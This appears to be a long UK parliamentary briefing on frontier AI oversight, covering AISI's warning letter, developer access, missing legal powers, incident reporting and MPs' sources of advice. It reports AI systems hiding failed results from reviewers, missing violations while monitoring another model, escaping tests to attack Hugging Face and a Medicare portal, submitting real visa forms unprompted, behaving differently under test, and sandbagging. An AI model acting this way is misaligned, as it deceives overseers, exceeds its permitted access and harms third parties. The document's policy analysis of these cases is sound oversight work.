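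A developer could instead try to monitor its models more closely in real use, since that would not depend on fooling them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is worried about this approach too. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces AISI's May 2026 study, which drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate them after an incident. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

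### What did AISI tell the Prime Minister?

AISI's two directors put these concerns together in a four-page letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes a risk that AI development will speed up just as people become less able to supervise it. Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day, and his office published it that day too (AI Security Institute, 2026). Advice to a prime minister usually stays private, so MPs saw the letter because Burnham chose to use it.

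The letter's argument starts with AI's growing role in building new AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the letter's figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. Nobody outside the companies has audited either figure. If the trend continued, AI systems could eventually improve themselves without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

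They also wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They had seen no reliable evidence that these techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model sometimes hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review transcripts that contained known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases. Surprisingly, it missed 51% when it could also read the written reasoning of the model it was checking. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. This is a practical problem because developers increasingly use one AI system to supervise another.

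The directors concluded that on the current course AI capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm, but said they "remain highly uncertain". An MP who quotes the warning should also quote the uncertainty. In the letter, the directors did not predict that control would fail, and they gave no probability.

The warning is worth considering despite its high uncertainty, since the directors could be wrong in either direction. Parliament regularly prepares for pandemics and floods without knowing when they will come. But the letter's evidence is uneven, because AISI measured the model's behaviour itself and took the figures on automated research from companies. A committee could usefully ask de Zoete which of his conclusions would still hold if the companies' figures were wrong, and what he would expect to see over the next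 six months if he were right.

### Have developers kept their promises on access?

AISI grew out of a friendly conversation in Downing Street in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI was improving even faster than they had expected, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

By the end of the Bletchley summit that November, nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford called this a "landmark agreement" and gave MPs two reasons for it: private companies did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and they were under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and Clifford doubted that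 it would feel able to wait so long again.

Within seven months, the SIT Committee, then under Greg Clark, reported that some developers had not given AISI the access it needed for testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee recommended that the next government name any developer that refused access and report the developer's justification. The Labour government elected that July does not appear to have published such a list.

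The AI Security Institute (AISI) did gain better access to models. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Google DeepMind later signed a research agreement with AISI. AISI tested more than 30 systems in two years, which is a respectable total, but some were already public, and MPs do not know how many systems it asked to test and could not.

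The problem returned in September 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records that Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security. The timing may be relevant, because AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident that summer and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). MPs could not tell whether Anthropic was reasonably waiting for the new security controls or had a less creditable reason.

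The refusal evidently did not last, because AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November. But Parliament learned of the dispute from a newspaper. Two and a half years after the SIT Committee asked for a public record of refusals, a list of every major model would still help. It would show when AISI asked for access, when it got it, and whether it had finished testing by the release. The government could publish this list without passing a law.

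### What can MPs conclude from evidence they cannot see?

AISI mainly has access to models, so it has less evidence about how fast a company's research is moving. This is presumably why its letter used the companies' own numbers. METR had more direct evidence because Anthropic gave it internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

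Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since anyone worried about a race between companies would not want to publish information that could speed it up. But the redactions leave MPs with a conclusion and very little evidence to test it against.

They can still judge the people who reached the finding. METR saw the full evidence and has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. It said in a separate review that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. But METR needs developers' goodwill to keep doing this work. Anthropic may also have welcomed the finding, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and rapid progress appeals to investors, even if it worries regulators.

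The redactions matter most for explaining the gains. With the full text, a reader might ask whether the gains came from AI doing research, extra computing power, or a set of tasks that happened to suit the latest models, but readers of the published version have to trust METR's explanation. The published version is enough to justify calling METR and Anthropic to give evidence, but it would be a poor basis for writing a particular number into law.

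An MP can also compare the finding with what the company says elsewhere. On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that a large speed-up was already under way. A committee could ask Anthropic to reconcile the two statements, and would not need to see any redacted material to do so. It could also hear METR in private, if Anthropic agreed to release METR from any duty of confidentiality.

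Two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now let some outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

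This improves on short visits because someone who is there every week can notice when a company changes its story. Anthropic likened its METR assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and punish the bank. METR can do neither, and it has no duty to tell a government what it finds. Even a narrow redaction can also remove the most important evidence. MPs could ask whether AISI can read the unredacted reports. If it can, someone who answers to a British minister could at least check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion.

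### Should access stay voluntary?

The case for the present informal arrangement is that it gives AISI access and flexibility that a law might not. Developers have let its staff test unreleased models, some with their safeguards off. A company under legal compulsion might hand over only what the statute required, as late as it allowed. Informal access can also change quickly as the technology develops. In 2023 Clifford was talking about chatbots, and three years later AISI was testing agents that break into networks unaided. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. Legislation is among the slowest ways for governments to respond. Most of these companies are also American, and they could react to a British demand by launching their models in Britain later,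 or not at all.

Supporters of a legal right reply that companies are more likely to refuse the tests that matter most. A company has little reason to refuse a test it expects to pass, but it has more if the model is alarming, or if a rival is about to launch and a week's delay would be expensive, which is the pressure Clifford described in 2023. Relying on companies' goodwill also limits how frank AISI can be with MPs. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go further and make AISI an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. It points out that Labour had promised to make the companies' commitments mandatory.

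The access record suggests that both sides are partly right. Voluntary cooperation has produced most of what Parliament knows about the newest models, and risking that for a badly drafted power would be foolish. But developers twice failed to provide access when AISI was supposed to have it, and each time the government had no remedy. AISI could hold a legal right of access, rarely use it, and stay on good terms with developers.

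Either approach would miss models in internal use if it covered only those a company is about to release. The 2023 promise was about testing before release, but AISI's letter is mostly about what AI systems do inside the companies that build them, where a model may spend months helping to design its successor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were also internal. A developer could keep every promise it made at Bletchley and still use its most capable model for some time before AISI saw it.

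## Which legal powers are missing?

In January 2026 an MP asked what ministers could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if AISI judged that it could seriously help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied 12 days later and named no power to do either. He said the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, and that AISI works with the companies to test safeguards. Ten months later, *Guardrails for growth* set out what the BIST Committee thinks the law lacks.

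### What can ministers do about a dangerous model?

Narayan's main example of an existing power was the Procurement Act 2023, which lets the government keep risky suppliers, including AI companies, out of public sector contracts. The Act could stop a department from buying the model, but it wouldn't stop someone from using the model to plan a chemical attack. He also mentioned legislation that protects against chemical and biological incidents. Those laws mostly cover dangerous materials and the people who misuse them, so the police could arrest an attacker while the model stayed on sale.

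A few other laws come closer. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the takeover of an AI company, but not the release of its products. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows regulations on AI safety, but mainly to deal with illegal content. The most drastic option, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days, but only if a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen. Ministers would find it hard to meet that test with a warning that a model might one day help a terrorist. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

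In practice ministers rely on persuasion. On 28 November Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Persuasion often works. Narayan told an MP in April that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before companies release them. But a power to stop a release matters when the company thinks its model is safe and AISI doesn't. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

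### What would developers have to disclose?

The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. Four are mainly about information: access to models, independent checks, safety evidence before release, and incident reports.

**Access to models.** AISI sees unreleased models because developers let it, and the committee wants statutory powers of access. The SIT Committee was already worried about the lack of such powers in 2024, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. If AISI had a legal right of access, a developer that refused would be breaking the law. Ministers would know about the refusal, and MPs could ask them what they had done about it instead of learning of it from the press.

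**Independent verification.** Developers mostly set the terms on which outsiders check their safety claims, and the committee considers the lack of independent verification a gap. MPs can rarely judge these claims themselves. If the law required independent verification, they could call the evaluator as a witness and ask whether a company's claim was sound. How far they could rely on the answer would depend largely on who appointed and paid the evaluator. Some company auditors have missed large frauds by well-paying clients despite a long-standing legal duty to be independent.

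**Safety evidence before release.** At present, AISI has to find a danger in whatever time the developer allows. A duty to produce safety evidence before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as a drug company must satisfy the medicines regulator before selling a new drug. MPs would also have a record of what the developer believed at release to compare with what happened later.

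The committee calls this "safety-proof evidence" in its summary, but nobody can currently provide it. Frontier models often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas patients in a drug trial can't change their biology to affect the findings. A regulator would have to judge whether a company's argument was good enough, and would sometimes be wrong.

**Incident reports.** No UK law specifically requires a developer to tell anyone when its agents escape from a test, and the committee wants reporting to be mandatory. Of the four powers, this one would probably help Parliament most. If ministers received the reports, they could tell Parliament how many serious incidents there had been in a year and which companies were involved, and would find it much harder to claim they didn't know.

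### When could the government step in?

Another four gaps concern decisions about a model, from training it to releasing it.

**Acceptable risk.** The first gap the committee lists is that there is no agreed definition of which harms matter and how much risk is too much. Developers now set their own thresholds in their safety policies and can change them. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage.

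The committee says such decisions should rest with the government, "accountable to Parliament". MPs could then debate and vote on a definition, and ask ministers whether a particular model exceeded it. Ministers may find these decisions harder than setting up a regulator. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

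**Training and internal use.** The committee wants controls on how companies train models, use them internally and contain them. A law that applied only to public release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The committee's chapter on this refers to "enforceable containment", which suggests that someone could check whether a test environment was properly isolated and penalise the company if it wasn't. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential, so the public learns little.

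**Power to stop.** Narayan's January answer exposed the lack of this power. The committee is concerned with powers to restrict a model as well as to halt it, and restriction would often be the better choice. Once thousands of British businesses have built services on a model, switching it off could itself do a lot of damage. A regulator might instead order the company to disable one dangerous ability or limit it to vetted users.

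Giving ministers a legal power to stop dangerous models would help Parliament hold them to account. At the moment, a minister who does nothing about such a model can correctly say that the law provides no way to stop it. If ministers had the power and chose not to use it, MPs could demand their reasons and the advice behind the decision.

Anyone can download an open-weight model once it is published, and no legal order can retrieve the copies. The developer therefore can't fix a dangerous fault in all of them, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. For this reason, the committee wants stronger safeguards for open-weight releases. Any useful check has to happen before publication, so a regulator's mistake would be harder to correct here than in any other case.

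### Who pays, and who can speak up?

The last two gaps on the committee's list are liability and protection for whistleblowers.

On liability, Byrne's committee has support from another cross-party body, the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its MPs and peers reported in September that the large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that these organisations often have less money and are badly placed to spot the risks. A hospital that buys an AI system, for instance, can't inspect how the developer trained it.

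Someone harmed by an escaped agent may never have had a contract with the developer, so in England they would probably have to prove negligence. The best evidence of that would be in the developer's records. Clearer liability rules would make compensation easier to get. They might also help MPs, because a court can order a company within its jurisdiction to disclose documents, and evidence read out in open court becomes public.

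British law already protects workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. Much of what worries staff at AI companies may fall outside these categories, since a company that ignores its own safety policy isn't necessarily breaking any law. Workers can report a matter to an MP with the same protection as if they had gone to a regulator, but only if it falls within the remit of an officially listed body, and no existing regulator is responsible for how companies build frontier models. New legal duties for developers would automatically widen the protection, because it already covers breaches of legal duties. However, most of the relevant employees work in California and depend on the law there.

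### How would the new powers fit together?

The committee doesn't think a single law could deal with all ten gaps. It proposes five approaches and says each has limitations on its own.

| Approach | What it would do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted laws and regulation | Deal with known risks, such as failure to report incidents | New risks appear faster than new laws |
| A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm | Cover dangers that Parliament hasn't foreseen | Vague until regulators or courts say what it requires |
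| A digital rights framework | Give people protections and remedies | A remedy mostly helps after the harm |
| Criminalising misuse of models for harm | Punish people who use AI as a weapon | Doesn't deter an AI agent, or someone beyond the reach of British police |
| International cooperation and a convention | Reach developers that British law can't | Slow, and depends on the United States and China |

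The duty to prevent harm is probably the most important of these for frontier AI. British employers have had a similar general duty since 1974, when Parliament required them to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable. That law did not list every dangerous machine, and it still applies now that most machines of that time have been replaced. It works partly because inspectors visit workplaces and because inspectors and employers know from long experience what good practice looks like. There is very little such experience with frontier AI, so a company accused of breaking its duty could argue that nobody had known what to do.

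Someone would also have to enforce the rules. The committee stresses that AISI is "not a regulator", and there is a good case for giving that job to a separate body. Companies may be more open with researchers who can't fine them. AISI also runs dangerous tests itself. If it had been the regulator when its own agents attacked outsiders in July, it would have had to decide whether to punish itself. Aviation has a similar split, with the Civil Aviation Authority regulating airlines and a different body investigating the causes of accidents.

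The argument against separation is that very few people understand these models well enough to regulate them, and most can earn far more at a developer. Two public bodies might compete for the same few experts. A regulator could reduce that competition by relying on AISI for technical work and making the legal decisions itself. The choice of department would also affect scrutiny by Parliament. A regulator under BIST would come within Byrne's remit, but it would be unclear which committee should scrutinise one under the Cabinet Office, as it is with AISI now.

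The committee asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. Without one, ministers could respond to MPs' questions about frontier AI by accurately citing a bill on cyber-security or deepfakes, even though that bill would not fill the gap in the law.

### Would reporting laws have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI connected them to the attack. The table counts deadlines from 20 July. New York's row is hypothetical because its law does not take effect until January 2027. The last row assumes that a British law would copy New York's deadline.

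| Rules | Who would receive the report | Deadline | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK practice in July 2026 | Nobody | None | No specific duty on developers |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August (15 days) | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 23 July (72 hours) | Doubtful, because the definition largely follows California's |
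| A UK duty of the kind the committee wants | A British regulator | 23 July (if 72 hours) | Yes, if it covered evasion of safeguards |

When the committee wrote to developers in September, it gave the evasion of safeguards as one example of a serious incident, so a law based on its work should cover the break-in.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that California officials said the break-in, in which about 700 agents attacked another company, fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law mostly counts incidents that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in was an early test of the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance around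 the world.

GovAI also records that OpenAI notified the authorities in the European Union. Because Britain has left the EU, it had no right to that notification. Even the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

A shorter deadline would hardly have changed when people heard about this incident, because OpenAI disclosed it within a day of making the connection. It would have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian agency about a breach it had recorded by 12 August. If the law covered the breach, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August.

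Requiring companies to report near misses would help more. If the alert that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June had counted as a reportable near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the break-in was under way. Someone at the regulator would still have had to read the report, understand it and act on it. OpenAI's staff had the same information and did not stop the test, so an official with less knowledge might not have stopped it either.

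GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests protecting companies that report early and candidly. This would make candour less risky, although generous protection could let a careless developer escape punishment by confessing. GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to identify who an AI agent belongs to, which Hugging Face apparently could not do in July.

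Near-miss reporting could leave a regulator with thousands of trivial reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a borderline case. Anthropic was testing a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Nobody processed them and the harm was close to nil, but a regulator would want to know that a model had moved from a failed exercise to a live government system without being told to.

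The White House has since said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and in October it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The US government has more influence over these companies than the UK government does. The US rules could leave British ministers less informed than American officials about incidents that affect Britain.

Incident reports sent to a regulator don't automatically reach Parliament. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries. A British law could require the regulator to tell a parliamentary committee the number and type of incidents every few months, without the technical details. MPs would have to write that requirement into the bill, because a regulator would probably prefer to keep the reports to itself.

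### Is it enough to regulate AI where people use it?

Ministers have a reasonable case for regulating AI at the point of use. The same model can summarise a novel or suggest a dose of medicine, and the medicines regulator understands dosing better than a general AI regulator would. Most harms that constituents complain about also come from particular uses. In April Narayan defended the policy for the "vast majority" of AI systems, and that defence is hard to dispute.

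But he was answering a question about AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, and such systems are presumably among the small minority his phrase leaves out. The Hugging Face break-in did not happen at an ordinary point of use. No bank, hospital or school was using the agents, so their regulators were not responsible for what OpenAI did.

*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, argues that regulating the models as well could reduce the overall burden. A single regulator could deal with a fault in an underlying model, which every company using that model might otherwise have to deal with separately. The post also argues that a law would mostly enforce promises AI developers have already made.

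In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes criticised the government's preference for waiting to see how the technology develops. He wanted the government's AI principles put into law, and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that calls the current approach "chronically insufficient".

The argument about burdens is plausible but unproven. A regulator for AI models would add another body to a system that the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls "patchy and confused" and in which nobody coordinates the existing regulators. If each existing regulator kept its own rules for AI, businesses would face more regulation. The new regulator also could not foresee every use of a general-purpose system. The strongest case is for a narrow law that covers the few most capable models and the risks that nobody else regulates, and leaves the rest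 of current policy unchanged.

### Could British law reach American and Chinese developers?

The committee accepts that most developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction. The usual reply is that a country can set conditions for selling to its people. Foreign carmakers meet British safety rules, and the EU's AI law applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. Google DeepMind is in London, and the other large American developers have British customers they would not want to lose.

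Ofcom's recent experience suggests caution about relying on a legal power to demand information. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 under the Online Safety Act for not answering an information request. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more likely to comply, because they have far more business in Britain. But they could also leave, since Britain has only roughly 3% of the world economy and a company might decide that staying was not worth handing over sensitive records.

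Conditions of sale work much better for the products Britons buy than for what happens before a product exists in a Californian laboratory, where the July break-in started. Britain could require a company that sells here to report serious incidents anywhere in the world, but it could not send inspectors to check that the reports were complete. This is the best argument for the committee's fifth approach. Alongside its report, the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention.

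### Would rules cost Britain access and investment?

Companies might respond to a law by cooperating less, but the informal arrangement doesn't guarantee access either. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports MPs' warning that recent American restrictions on some AI models, such as Anthropic's, show the danger of relying on allies for important technology. British regulation didn't cause those restrictions, which Washington imposed.

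Some of the companies now say they want rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) says it is time to require governments to test the most advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements. The Prime Minister told the Liaison Committee that some people in leading laboratories had said "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). These statements make it harder for a minister to claim that any regulation would drive the companies away.

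MPs shouldn't read too much into AI companies' statements of support for regulation. OpenAI asks for "harmonized" frameworks, and a company can support a common international rule while opposing an extra British one. Large developers can also afford compliance costs that would hurt a start-up. MPs can better judge a company's support by whether it still backs a particular bill once that bill contains deadlines and fines.

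Britain could keep the extra work small by requiring developers to send it a copy of any incident report they make to California, New York or the EU. This rule would have given British officials the notification that OpenAI sent to the EU. It would not have produced a report where those governments required none, so it could only be a start.

The committee also argues that safety rules would help growth, because people won't use AI they don't trust. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to economic output each year over the next decade, but that figure doesn't measure how much regulation would increase trust, or how much trust would increase use. The committee has a stronger case that testing and checking AI could become a British export, since AISI has already built unusual expertise. But a rule that made companies stop sharing models with AISI would weaken that expertise.

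### Do open-weight models make controls pointless?

Strict rules for OpenAI would achieve little if a criminal could download an equally capable Chinese model. The committee expects open-weight models to spread quickly because they are cheap, and AISI has found that the best of them are only months behind closed models at hacking.

The reply is that even a few months' warning is useful. If AISI finds that a new closed model can break into a certain type of network, hospitals and banks have some time to repair their systems before a downloadable model can do the same. This warning depends on access and reporting, which are among the powers the committee wants. Rules can also cover companies that have released open weights and have staff in Britain, such as Meta.

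This reply is reasonable but limited, because it implies that the controls are temporary. No British regulator could stop a developer in China from publishing a model, and blocking one website would not remove the copies on others. A law against misuse would help the police prosecute someone in Britain, but only after an attempt. Britain would have to rely mainly on better defences against these models and on an agreement with China, which may have its own reasons to worry about what its developers release.

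Controls on training and internal testing would still be useful no matter how many open models were in circulation, because closed models can also escape from a company's tests, as OpenAI's did in July.

### What has the government said?

The formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027, but Burnham responded to much of it on 30 November, 12 days after publication. He gave the Liaison Committee four principles: people should stay in control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good. Byrne told him that these echoed many of the report's principles.

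They do overlap on reporting and independent checks, and Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. But companies aren't obliged to follow a principle. According to the official account of his announcement, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The account contains no promise of a law giving AISI a right of access, or of a power to stop a release, and no mention of liability or whistleblowers. Burnham plans to seek international agreement on the principles through the G20, and AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the group's meeting in Miami.

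He may reasonably want to avoid a British law that clashes with an agreement reached a few months later. But a slow negotiation could become a reason to leave the gaps open, including those that Britain could fill alone. The G20 does not prevent Parliament from protecting whistleblowers who work in London, or from requiring Google DeepMind to report incidents there.

The government's main legislative promise is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines for companies that neglect security. If an escaped agent attacked a British hospital, the authorities would be more likely to hear about it quickly. But the hospital would have to make the report, and it might not know whose agent was responsible. The bill as described does not require the developer to report the attack.

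## Does Parliament have expert and independent advice?

MPs need someone to explain frontier AI to them before they can write good rules for it or tell whether a company is following those rules. Parliament employs its own researchers, who are independent of AI developers, but they also cover subjects as varied as pensions and batteries and work mostly from published material. People with first-hand knowledge of frontier models have usually worked for or with a developer, and several people who shaped British AI policy now work for Anthropic.

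### Where do members get technical advice?

The House of Commons Library publishes briefings that anyone can read and answers MPs' questions in confidence. The confidential service includes fact-checking and policy analysis, according to w4mp's *NEW*, a notice on a website for MPs' staff. An MP can therefore ask what a jailbreak is without publicly revealing that they don't know. The House of Lords has its own Library, which prepares briefings for debates.

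The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses. It focuses on subjects where the research is new or complicated, and consults outside experts widely before publishing, according to POST's *What we do*. Staff write and peer-review everything that POST and the Commons Library produce, though they sometimes use AI tools to find information or refine a draft, under rules set out in POST's *Editorial policy*.

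POST is small, with 13 permanent staff to cover all of science and social science, according to *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026), an article in the *BioLaw Journal*. In November 2026 it reached number 783 in its main series of briefings, or roughly 20 a year since the late 1980s. In early December, UK Parliament's *All publications*, a list of recent research for members, had 347 entries, and Parliament's *POST* page had 12. Neither list gives a start date, so they are only a rough guide to how Parliament's researchers divide the work.

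POST has to divide its time between AI and other subjects. Two of the six recent articles in w4mp's *Are you making the most of POST* (2025) were about AI in mental healthcare. Doctoral students provide some extra help. They usually spend three months at Parliament and may work on a briefing or assist a select committee with an inquiry, according to Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with parliament* (2026).

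Each select committee also has a small staff, who prepare questions for hearings and draft reports. A committee can appoint specialist advisers too. These are outside experts, often academics, who work part-time on an inquiry and must declare their interests.

For anything more technical, committees mostly rely on witnesses. In April 2026 the Business and Trade Committee began its inquiry into AI and work by hearing from two computer scientists, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, an American academic who studies AI safety. Academics can usually speak more freely than company staff, but few have seen a frontier model before its release.

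### What can a member learn from Parliament's own researchers?

Elizabeth Rough's briefing on AI safety came out on 12 October, the day before MPs questioned the developers, and would have been a good introduction for a member who knew little about the subject. Rough separates two approaches to safety that people often confuse. One tries to make the model itself reliable and secure, while the other also considers who is using it and where. She covers everyday harms, such as biased medical tools, and the dispute over whether superintelligence is possible.

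The summary on the Library's website cites OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in, a minister's statement on the summer's incidents in general, and the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* on the government's planned response team. These are sensible sources, but an MP who wanted to check OpenAI's account would need a different one.

The House of Lords Library went further into loss of control, in a briefing for a short debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, had asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable after a warning from the head of MI5. The briefing distinguishes two ways of losing control:

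- **Passive:** people stop supervising AI properly, because it works too fast to follow, because they trust it too much, or because their competitors have already handed the work over.
- **Active:** an AI system undermines its operators' control, either because somebody designed it to or because its goals differ from theirs. It might, for example, hide what it can do by deliberately failing tests.

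Peers who read the briefing were well prepared for the summer. It also covered a 2025 RAND Europe study, commissioned by the government, which recommended that governments consider compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Byrne's committee listed both among its ten gaps 16 months later. The briefing also records that in January 2025 ministers said they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, and a member could ask what happened to that plan.

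But the briefing dated quickly. It reported that experts agreed AI systems were "currently not capable of undermining human control", although some had begun to show basic versions of the necessary skills. Six months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. The experts probably meant something much more serious, but a peer who repeated that sentence in July would have sounded complacent. Ten of the briefing's first 18 references are to the *International AI Safety Report*, mostly the January 2025 edition, which was almost a year old by the time of the debate.

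### What can't Parliament's researchers see?

Neither Library can test an unreleased model or read what AISI tells a developer in confidence. Select committees have more authority to ask for information, but they can also be refused. On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later.

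In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated that the redacted material could help other developers and added that it was commercially sensitive. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was keeping under review. She also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

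Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said White's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. The new request addresses most of Anthropic's stated objection, since rivals would learn nothing from a document that stayed secret. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, because the committee has 11 members as well as staff.

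If Anthropic agreed, the committee would need a specialist to judge whether the hidden data supports METR's explanation for the company's faster progress. AISI has suitable people, but they work for ministers. The committee could appoint a specialist adviser, but few people would qualify, because the adviser would have to understand how frontier companies do research without working for one of Anthropic's competitors.

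### Lord Booth-Smith and Anthropic

Anthropic's witness on 13 October, Lord Booth-Smith, was a member of the House of Lords. He was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, became a peer in 2024 and joined Anthropic in May 2025. Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith* lists him as Anthropic's head of external affairs, a post he held before becoming a regional head of policy.

Two sets of rules applied to him. The first was the government's Business Appointment Rules, which restrict the jobs former ministers and officials take. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which the government has since replaced, set the conditions in its *Advice Letter* (2025). He could never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving Downing Street, he could not lobby the government, deal with it on Anthropic's behalf, or advise the company on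 policies he had worked on. Ministers and officials could still contact him.

ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) records that he left in May 2024, so the two-year conditions had expired about five months before the hearing. They would not have applied anyway, because they covered his dealings with the government and a select committee is part of Parliament.

The second set of rules is the Lords' own Code of Conduct. Peers receive no salary and may have other jobs, but they must register those jobs and not lobby for pay. In particular, a peer may not use Parliament to win a benefit exclusively for a company that pays them.

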